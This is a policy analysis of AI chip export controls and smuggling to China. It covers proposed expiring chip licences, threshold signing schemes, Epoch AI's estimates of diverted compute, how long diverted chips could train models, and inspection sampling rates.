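Buyers outside China are a better test, because most of their governments have no policy of replacing Nvidia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He worries the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", and says honest customers who have already passed screening now face a new layer of compliance.

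The November rule can delay a Malaysian company's next order, but it doesn't affect the chips already in its data centre. If those chips needed weekly licences, a similar change of policy in Washington could stop them working too. The company would have good reason to worry, because American policy on the H20 changed direction within four months in 2025.

Yet Rudometkin, who has an interest in selling as many chips as he can, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. Some buyers might accept chip licences if that also helped them get approved. They also have few alternatives for now, because AMD is American and would presumably have to follow the same rules, and Chinese factories cannot make enough comparable chips for their own market. Customers would probably leave slowly at first, then faster as other suppliers improved.

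### Power over everyone who computes

The civil liberties objection is that expiring licences could harm lawful owners even if every machine works as intended. Whoever grants renewals can decide who may keep using their chips, and may come to use that power for purposes unrelated to smuggling.

In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, objected to a California bill that would make phone manufacturers include a kill switch to deter theft. The group said the bill did not make clear who could activate the switch, and that police or criminals could exploit it. California passed the law anyway. Phone owners could turn the feature off, which gave them far more control than a data centre would have under compulsory chip licences.

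Proposals for chip licences already include wider uses, such as the Compute Pause Button. People who think advanced AI may be catastrophic regard this as a major benefit. An opponent would say that a government could use the same power against a newspaper's data centre, or against a foreign ally during a trade dispute.

Governments can already block exports, impose sanctions and get court orders to seize equipment, but these powers have important limits. An export ban does not stop chips already delivered, and a seizure usually requires officials to go to a particular building with legal authority to enter it. An authority that withheld licence renewals could stop chips in dozens of countries from one office, without the help of any local court.

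It could also do so without making a formal decision. If officials leave an application unanswered, the chip stops, and its owner has no order to challenge. In other fields, the Administrative Procedure Act generally keeps a federal licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that provision and from the earlier Act's rules on judicial review. If Congress put chip licences under export law without removing these exemptions, owners would lack this protection against delay.

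Designers could build some limits into the chip itself, such as the baseline ruleset in the flexHEG proposal. A small hospital system might be able to run on the minimum of computing these limits allow, but a company that trains large models could not.

### Who should hold the signing keys

Much of the danger depends on who signs the licences. The manufacturer would be the simplest choice, because it already signs firmware and knows its chips' identities. But Nvidia could refuse to renew licences for second-hand chips to sell new ones, and it would have to judge customers who bring it revenue. The Commerce Department has no such conflict of interest, but it answers to a president whose policy may change, and foreign buyers would see every renewal as a favour from Washington.

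An independent licensing authority could avoid some of these problems. The law might give it a fixed budget, a narrow list of grounds for refusal and a duty to renew in all other cases. It would still have to obey its home country's courts and legislature, so a foreign customer might trust it more than the Commerce Department but not completely.

Several bodies could share the power instead. In a threshold scheme, each holds a separate key or part of a key, and a licence is valid only if a set number of them sign it. If any three of five signers were enough, a thief would have to compromise three to issue a false licence, and a government that controlled one or two could not block a genuine one.

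Sharing would also make outages rarer. If a single signer is down 1 per cent of the time, chip owners cannot renew their licences for more than three and a half days a year. With five such signers, at least three have to be down at once to stop renewals, which would happen for about five minutes a year if their failures were unrelated. They might well be related, since a bug in software they all used could stop them together.

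A higher threshold makes licences harder to obtain illicitly but easier to block. With *n* signers and a threshold of *t*, any *t* of them can issue a licence, and any *n* − *t* + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. If the five signers raised their threshold from three to four, a thief would need four keys, but two unwilling signers could halt every chip. Lowering it to two would protect lawful owners better, since four signers would have to refuse, but a smuggler could keep his chips running with the help of any two.

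It also matters whether the signers are independent. Five offices of the American government might all follow one presidential order. Signers in different countries would be harder to pressure, but the American government would be reluctant to let foreign governments renew licences for chips it believed had gone to China.

Due process would protect owners in individual cases. Before refusing a renewal, the authority could be required to explain its reasons to the owner, hear a response and allow an appeal to someone who had not made the decision, with the licences continuing in the meantime. A reported theft would need little of this, because the lawful owner would want the chips disabled. A dispute like Megaspeed's would be much more difficult, because an authority that waited for proof would still have been renewing the company's licences in late 2026, while one that acted on suspicion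 in 2024 might have shut down a lawful business.

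## Whether diverted chips are enough to train a frontier model

The risks to lawful owners would be hard to justify if diverted chips were too few or too scattered to matter. Nobody has counted them, but *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives the most thorough public estimate. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the time and 3 per cent of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would have supplied more than half of China's total.

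### Two ways to estimate what nobody has counted

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways, from cases of chips leaving the authorised supply chain and from the market for them inside China.

The diversion estimate uses twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case contributes 141,000, assuming that everything the intermediary bought went to China and that half the chips were B200s. Megaspeed contributes 111,000, based on the gap between the 136,000 or more chips it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites.

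Both numbers could be much too high, so the model varies the Super Micro figure from half to all of its full value, and the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China from zero to 50,000. It also subtracts about a fifth in case the allegations are wrong or exaggerated. It then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered.

The estimate depends heavily on what share of all smuggling the known cases are assumed to represent. In a rough version of the calculation, three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest, reduced by a fifth, come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If the known cases are 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they are 25 per cent, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. These rough totals span nearly the whole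 interval that Epoch AI reports for the method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000.

The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent is. It reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it leaves unknown how many smugglers have never been caught. The top of the assumed range also differs between the main text (80 per cent) and a note (60 per cent). Using 60 per cent would raise the low end of the rough estimate to 250,000.

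The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales up the total to include chips that companies import for themselves, assuming that sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. For example, if 75 sellers sold 2,000 chips each, they would sell 150,000 a year, and the whole trade would be about 183,000. This method gives a higher median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

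Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. Averaging narrows the interval, but the two methods share some evidence, including several brokers who appear in both lists. If errors in the same press reports affected both estimates, the combined interval is too narrow.

Earlier estimates were lower, though well within the same range. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on that figure to estimate the number for 2025. Epoch AI adds the two estimates to get 378,000 chips, compared with 466,000 in its own model. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 452,000 compared with 663,000, because Epoch AI thinks that more of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s rather than older A100s, and that about half of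 the 2025 chips were Blackwells. The three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria used the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

### From a stock of chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed put to use × seconds

An H100 can do 10^15 FLOP a second, so at 40 per cent use it contributes 4 × 10^14. Ten thousand H100s would together do 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, would therefore take them 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years. The table applies the same calculation to the quantities above and to the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China in the spring of 2025, about a fifth of the Super Micro total.

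| H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Illustrative cluster | 4 years |
| 29,000 | Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers | 500 days |
| 141,000 | Super Micro case, all $2.5 billion | 100 days |
| 290,000 | All smuggling through 2025, low estimate | 50 days |
| 660,000 | All smuggling through 2025, median | 22 days |
| 1,600,000 | All smuggling through 2025, high estimate | 9 days |

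On these numbers, the chips in one criminal case might have been enough for a very large training run. But the calculation assumes that all the chips are in one well-connected cluster and are used only for that run. Nobody has reported a cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents in China, so the lower rows show total capacity, not a run that anyone could start.

The conversion between chip types is also approximate. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes a B200 worth about two and a half H100s. But much training uses 16-bit numbers, and the links between chips may limit a run more than arithmetic speed does. The number of chips in the Super Micro case is uncertain too. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-chip server. At the higher server price assumed earlier, $2.5 billion would buy only about 88,000 H100-equivalents,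 and the run would take over five months.

### How concentrated the chips are

Reporters who looked at the Chinese market in 2024 mostly found chips being sold in small quantities. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, many of whom said they received dozens of chips a month, and a vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. One of the larger known orders, according to The Information, came from an electrical appliance maker and was for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Those chips would take more than 16 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

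The trade seems to have become more concentrated in 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China between April and July, while the US ban on the H20 was in force, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, that would be about 10,000 chips. The intermediary in the Super Micro case allegedly bought far more.

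Chips sold through one large intermediary don't always end up in one large cluster. The brokers in the Super Micro case could have sold to one buyer or many. Press reports name Alibaba as the recipient, which Alibaba denies. If the reports are right, many of the chips may have ended up together. A buyer could also assemble a cluster from several resellers if it found enough servers of the same type and the network equipment to connect them.

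Nvidia argues that diverted servers don't last because they get no official support. This is partly right, because large clusters break down constantly. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, according to its 2024 paper. Faulty chips and their memory caused 220 of them. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of the cluster in a year. That probably overstates the damage, because some chips recover after a reset.

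An owner with no warranty could cover such losses by keeping spares or paying for repairs. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies, mostly in Shenzhen, were repairing Nvidia chips that China was not supposed to have, and one company said it repaired up to 500 a month. The lack of support therefore makes a smuggled cluster more expensive and gradually smaller, but is unlikely to prevent a three-month training run.

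### Who has trained on restricted chips

The most specific allegation concerns DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap, capable models alarmed American investors in early 2025. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to the Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. If the location is right, the chips were diverted, because American rules barred Blackwell shipments to China.

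The Insider's Russian article *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* says press reports in December 2025 had already described smugglers taking servers apart and bringing DeepSeek's Blackwells into China. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen nothing to substantiate this and thought it far-fetched. It declined to comment on the official's claim in February, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. None of this is public proof that smuggled Blackwells reached DeepSeek.

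In November, the independent group Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The group examined models whose parameters are public. Before training, a developer sets a model's parameters to random numbers, and the order in which a graphics processor generates them depends on how many cores it has. Training changes these starting numbers but leaves traces of them. The group regenerated the starting numbers for many combinations of core count and settings, and looked for the combination that matched the traces.

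Since April 2026, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released six models that matched Blackwell chips. Their earlier models had matched Hopper chips. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The matches were much too strong to be chance, and the only other explanation the group found was specially configured AMD chips. The group ruled this out for one DeepSeek model and thought it very unlikely for the rest.

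This makes it very likely that someone started these models on Blackwells, which supports part of the official's claim. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the training ran on Blackwells, and the parameters can't show which country the chips were in. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware, which understands that Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad. Four of the six models matched the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia usually sells in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a tonne. These racks are harder to smuggle and maintain than ordinary servers, so renting is at least as likely as smuggling to explain those four models.

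The newest readable models from Alibaba, the alleged recipient of servers in the Super Micro case, matched Hopper chips. Its published models therefore show no visible sign of the largest alleged diversion. This doesn't rule out that Alibaba received the servers, because the method cannot tell a restricted H100 from the H800 that Nvidia once sold to China legally, and smuggled chips might have been used for other work.

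### How large the Chinese runs were

Unemployment Labs estimates that five of the models each needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. It has low confidence in these estimates, which rest on assumptions about the data and training efficiency. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, and DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048.

Three thousand Blackwells are equivalent to about 7,500 H100s, or little more than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Over 90 days they would perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the illustrative run in the table. So diverted chips are easily enough to train models like the best Chinese ones. It is much less certain that they are enough for the world's largest training runs, especially as developers seldom publish the size of those runs.

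The final training run is only part of a model's cost, because the developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs, and serving the model to customers. Unemployment Labs estimates that the Blackwells for the five final runs cost more than half a billion dollars, and that the companies' total spending on restricted chips is probably in the billions.

A small training run can also benefit from a larger one through distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model to help train its own. The American official said that DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distillation. If so, part of the computing that made the model good took place in American data centres, and disabling DeepSeek's chips would not undo it.

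Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms have made chips less of a bottleneck. Its example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors. But better algorithms also help companies with more chips, and DeepSeek apparently still wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite its efficiency. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows how badly they lack domestic chips.

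### Legal, domestic and rented chips

If a diverted chip stopped working, its owner would look for a replacement, mainly from legal imports, Chinese factories or foreign data centres. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and Chinese factories by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of these H100-equivalents were H20s, and Chinese buyers had paid almost $18 billion for the H20s.

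Legal imports might have grown greatly in 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, as Reuters reported, they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, which would come to $4,000 a chip, unless Nvidia booked most of the sales in other periods or not at all. Either way, Beijing could give Chinese developers more computing power by admitting those chips than a smuggler could in a year.

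Chinese-made chips have so far played a small part in training. According to CNAS, of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose hardware was public, only two had been trained on Chinese-made chips by 2025. More have probably followed. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model wholly on "AI ASIC superpods" (clusters of specialised AI chips), and Unemployment Labs found no sign of Nvidia hardware in the published parameters. A company can therefore train a model without Nvidia chips, but most companies that had a choice have used them.

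Renting chips has been the easiest alternative, because they stay with a lawful owner in a place where they are allowed. After October 2023, Chinese companies could not import the best chips but could apparently still use them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips.

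The Wall Street Journal reported that one installation in Malaysia would have about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use. That is around 90,000 H100-equivalents, which could do the run in the table in a little over five months. This single rental deal would provide more than half as much computing power as Epoch AI's figure for the whole Super Micro case, without any smuggling. Epoch AI leaves such chips out of its estimate, so its "third of China's compute" means a third of the compute physically in China.

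### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has since tried to close this route with an interim final rule on remote access (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs an export licence for advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. An H100 scores about 16,000 points, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. In three months, that many chips could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 0.5 per cent of the illustrative run.

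A data centre operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. The rule also covers changes of use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that imported chips for local customers needs authorisation before it rents that much capacity to a Chinese customer. Operators that already had such customers must get an export licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt if the data centre files a report.

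The rule does not ban rentals, since BIS will consider applications case by case. But according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS claims in the rule's preamble that its older rules already required an export licence for chips if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. BIS tells violators to report themselves. If BIS is right, some rentals of the past three years were already illegal.

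BIS's authority over remote access to chips is contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

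That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate's version. The Standard still described the Act as a proposal in early December, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January. If it passes, a court would have less reason to strike down the November rule.

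Enforcement would be difficult even with clear legal authority, because officials must rely on what the data centre knows about its customers and is willing to report. The main threat officials can make against an existing operator is to deny it more chips. Chip licences would give BIS a stronger threat, because it could refuse to renew them for a data centre that broke the rule. But those chips would be in the right country and belong to the right owner, so BIS would be going beyond diversion and exercising the wider control over lawful users that opponents fear.

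### If every diverted chip stopped

If all the smuggled chips in China had stopped working at the end of 2025, the country would have lost about 35 per cent of the AI computing power within its borders, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The low estimate is 19 per cent and the high one is 57 per cent. None of the chips had a licensing system that could have shut them down, but these figures give an upper limit on what perfect enforcement could achieve.

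China would probably have lost a smaller share of its most important training, because companies would have moved that work to the chips they still had. A training run that used 3,000 Blackwells needs the equivalent of 0.6 per cent of China's stock of legal and domestic chips. Companies would instead have had less computing power for serving customers, running experiments and training less important models. The next DeepSeek model might have come out some months late and been somewhat worse because the company had run fewer experiments.

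This assumes that the remaining chips were suitable and belonged to the developers that needed them, and many did not meet both conditions. An H20 has a sixth of the computing power of an H100, so replacing 3,000 Blackwells would take about 45,000 H20s, with far more links between them. A small developer that had spent most of its money on smuggled chips could not simply have taken over Tencent's. It would have had to rent, and how hard that was would have depended on how much capacity was available abroad.

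Much larger runs would have been the hardest to carry out without diverted chips. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes 141,000 H100-equivalents in one place. That is nearly an eighth of the entire legal and domestic stock, which was divided among many owners and included many slow chips. Few if any Chinese companies could have attempted such a run at home. But there is no public evidence that any of them had attempted one with diverted chips either, so they would have lost the option without any known project being stopped.

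Disabling the smuggled chips would have had almost no effect on frontier training outside China, because they made up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power and the leading American developers did not depend on them.

These shares are for the end of 2025, and no comparable estimate covers 2026. Disabling diverted chips would now hurt Chinese developers more if the remote-access rule stays in force and Beijing keeps the H200s in Hong Kong, because the developers would have fewer places to move their work. If either government relaxes its restrictions, a few large shipments or rental contracts could replace most of the smuggled computing power.

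## How soon a withheld licence takes away a chip's value

Nobody has yet stopped a smuggled chip by refusing it a licence, so how fast this would work can only be estimated by calculation. The estimate is the time the licensing authority takes to learn that the chip is gone, plus the time the chip's existing licence then takes to run out.

Suppose licences last *T* days and the authority learns of a diversion *D* days after it happens. Until then, the authority renews the chip's licence as usual. When it stops, the current licence has between zero and *T* days left, or *T*/2 on average if the timing is random. A diverted chip therefore works for an average of *D* + *T*/2 days after the diversion.

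At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s do about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The table multiplies that rate by the time left in three cases, for this haul and for smaller and larger ones.

| Case | Average days left | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, reported at once; weekly licences | 3.5 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Theft, reported at once; 90-day licences | 45 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
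| Front company, exposed after 180 days; 90-day licences | 225 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^26 |

OpenAI has never published the size of the training run for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand stolen H100s with weekly licences could do about 6 per cent of that computation before they stopped. With 90-day licences they could do nearly 80 per cent, and the front company's customer could do almost four times as much as GPT-4 needed. The largest training runs of 2026 were probably many times bigger than GPT-4's.

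The total computation that chips can do before their licences expire grows in proportion to the number of chips, so a large enough group can do a lot of work even under a short licence. Matching GPT-4's training compute would take about 165,000 H100s in 3.5 days, 13,000 in 45 days, or 2,600 in 225 days.

For the front company, most of the 225 days come from slow detection. If the authority replaced its 90-day licences with weekly ones, the average would fall by less than a fifth, to 183.5 days. If it kept the 90-day licences but found the front company after 30 days, the average would fall by two-thirds, to 75 days.

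The arithmetic probably overstates how long stolen chips would stay useful to a thief. He is not the registered owner and cannot apply for renewals, so he gains little even if the owner is slow to report the loss. He also has to unplug the servers to move them. In Petrie's firmware design, that would wipe the current allowance and leave only the spare licences stored on the machine. In Petrie's later design with security blocks, the spares would be useless too. The 3.5 and 45 days apply to licences that end on a calendar date, or to a meter that survives a power cut. With a calendar date, a weekly licence might well run out while the servers were still in transit.

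A front company can keep requesting new licences for servers running in China until it is caught. In the Super Micro case, detection may have taken up to seven months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025. With that delay and 90-day licences, the roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents in those shipments could have done about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

But officials may have been ready to act sooner. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public. The hold covered only servers that had not yet shipped, whereas with licensing, officials could have acted on the same suspicion by refusing to renew licences for servers already delivered.

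### Tying each renewal to a check

If renewal only requires filling in a form, a front company can renew indefinitely and pass the licence files on. Offline licensing does little against this kind of smuggling unless each renewal also requires evidence that the chip is where it should be.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function. A signed attestation would not be enough, because a chip in Shenzhen can sign one as well as a chip in Singapore, so the authority would also have to time the reply.

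If a chip must pass a location check at each renewal, a diverted chip fails its first check after diversion and stops working when its current licence ends. Nobody has to discover the diversion separately, so *D* drops out and the average time until the chip stops working becomes *T*/2. With 90-day licences, the front company's 225 days would shrink to 45.

Tying licence renewal to location checks would remove the checks' main attraction, which was that mistakes did little harm. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator can treat a slow reply as suspicious and assume the chip is in a forbidden country whenever the timing cannot rule that out. This rule is cautious if a failed check leads only to an inspection, but if it led to a refused renewal, it could halt a legitimate data centre that has a congested connection or is near the Chinese border. The authority could issue one short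 licence while it investigates, but a smuggler's customer would get the extra days too.

Timed checks also prevent licensing from working fully offline. A technician can carry licences into an isolated data centre on a drive, but a landmark server can only time replies sent over a network. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict with isolated networks among the unsolved problems of location verification. An isolated site would need an exception, a special connection for the checks, or visits from inspectors.

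In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends starting with timed replies and adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and a dishonest operator could now use AI to generate the footage. Avellar also notes that timed replies give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Licensing would make that gap less serious, since an uninstalled chip does no work and would have to pass a check before getting its next licence.

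### How many chips to inspect

With the random checks described earlier, inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a large site were missing, 22 checks would detect at least one missing chip about nine times in ten. If half were missing, four checks would do slightly better. If only one in a hundred were missing, inspectors would need about 230 checks to reach the same nine-in-ten chance.

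These odds assume that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing. Fortune (2026) reported that the replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled a Commerce Department audit. If a convincing dummy replaces every missing server, an inspector who only reads labels will find nothing, however many he checks. If he mistakes a dummy for a real server nine times in ten, a site that has lost a tenth of its chips looks like one that has lost a hundredth, and he needs 230 checks instead of 22. Requiring each sampled machine to produce a fresh attestation in front of him would bring the number back to 22, provided he made sure that the reply came from that machine and not, over a network cable, from the real one in China.

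Sampling was proposed before chip licences were. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) suggested that sellers register each controlled chip with BIS and that officials then check a random selection. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand, at a cost of less than $5 million. By the same arithmetic, if about one chip in 2,200 is missing, 5,000 checks have a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. At the time, discovering a case of smuggling could "take years, if it is uncovered at all", according to American officials they cited.

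In the more recent *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald calculates that about 70 site inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of any particular chip within six months, provided that inspectors went more often to the sites with the most chips. If the chance of detection were the same every month, detection would take about two months on average. Under ninety-day licences, a diverted chip would then work for 105 days, less than half of the 225 in the table.

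Grunewald puts the cost of inspections at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. BIS could not carry them out with its present staff. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and two million AI chips alone would need 1,680. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors whom BIS accredits and can penalise. This would supply the inspectors, but they would depend for their fees on the companies they inspect.

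Inspecting chips once, on delivery, cannot replace inspecting them repeatedly. Epoch AI reports that the appliance maker's order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed, but it still counts all 2,400 as diverted.

A gap in a site's inventory shows that the site has lost chips but doesn't identify all of them. Under export law alone, the inspector would have to work through the inventory while the owner stalled. A licensing authority could refuse to renew any of the site's licences until the owner accounted for every serial number. This would put pressure on a front company, but also on any honest customers renting the remaining chips.

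### Why licences cannot be very short

Signing the licences would be the smallest burden of a short licence term. A million chips with weekly licences would need 52 million licences a year, or fewer than two a second, and an ordinary computer can sign much faster than that. In Petrie's design each security block needs its own licence, so the total is larger. In one calculation he assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for each block. That comes to two billion licences a day, which a small data centre could still handle.

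A timed reply can accompany every weekly renewal, but inspectors could not visit every site each week. A practical scheme would probably automate the frequent checks and require the owner to pass an inspection once or twice a year to remain eligible for renewal.

Short licences also leave chips more exposed to failures at the licensing authority. A two-day outage would stop 29 per cent of chips with weekly licences and no spare licences, but only about 2 per cent of those with 90-day licences.

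The chip's memory also limits how short licences can be in Petrie's firmware design. The most secure place to record used licences is a bank of microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie suspects that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence uses up one fuse and the chip is to work for five years, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences that last at least about 18 days each. With 30 spare fuses, the minimum would be about two months.

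Restarts make this worse, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence and has to use a fuse for the next one. If a chip with 100 spare fuses restarted at random about once a month, the minimum term would rise to about four weeks. Weekly licences, as in Petrie's example, would therefore be impossible on such a chip. A cautious authority would choose a term longer than the minimum, because an honest owner's chip could never accept another licence once its fuses ran out.

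New hardware could remove the limit. Petrie calculates that about 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years, and his main 2025 design needs none, because it relies on fresh random numbers. But he also suggests adding some blocks that use no cryptography, in case someone breaks the cryptography in the others. Each would share a 10,000-bit secret with the authority, and each licence would reveal 50 bits of it. Daily licences could expose the whole secret in 200 days, so Petrie proposes monthly licences for these blocks.

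For H100s and similar chips already in use, the realistic choice may be between 90-day and roughly monthly licences. Petrie's fallback, in which the chip requests permission every time it starts, would allow shorter terms on these chips.

### Stockpiled licences

Each unused spare licence gives the owner another *T* days, so with *k* spares the average time before the chip stops working rises from *D* + *T*/2 to *D* + *T*/2 + *kT*. If four spare weekly licences were on the machine when the thief took it, they would extend the stolen chip's average life from 3.5 days to 31.5. Ten thousand H100s could do about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, nine times as much as without the spares. An authority that issues weekly licences thirteen at a time has hardly more control than one that issues 90-day licences.

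The authority cannot ban spare licences, because honest owners need some for outages, but the proof of use that Petrie recommends would limit them. The chip would include its latest licence number in a signed attestation, and the authority would issue only enough new licences to restore the agreed reserve. An owner could no longer build up a year's supply by applying early and often, but could still keep the permitted reserve. A front company that learned of an investigation would make sure its reserve was full.

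If licences counted clock cycles, a front company's customer could switch off the chips when the company expected to be exposed, and save the remaining 90 days of use for an important training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting an expiry date in the licence, which would prevent this on a chip with a protected clock.

### Chips that never needed a licence

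Withholding a licence has no effect on a chip whose firmware does not require one, and that includes every AI chip diverted so far. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips in China amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent use, they could do about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the table's total for the front company's 10,000 chips before they stopped.

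These chips will wear out slowly. Even if 9 per cent failed every year, a pessimistic rate suggested by Meta's experience with Llama 3, more than 60 per cent would still work after five years. Their share of the world's computing power would fall much faster, as faster chips came into use.

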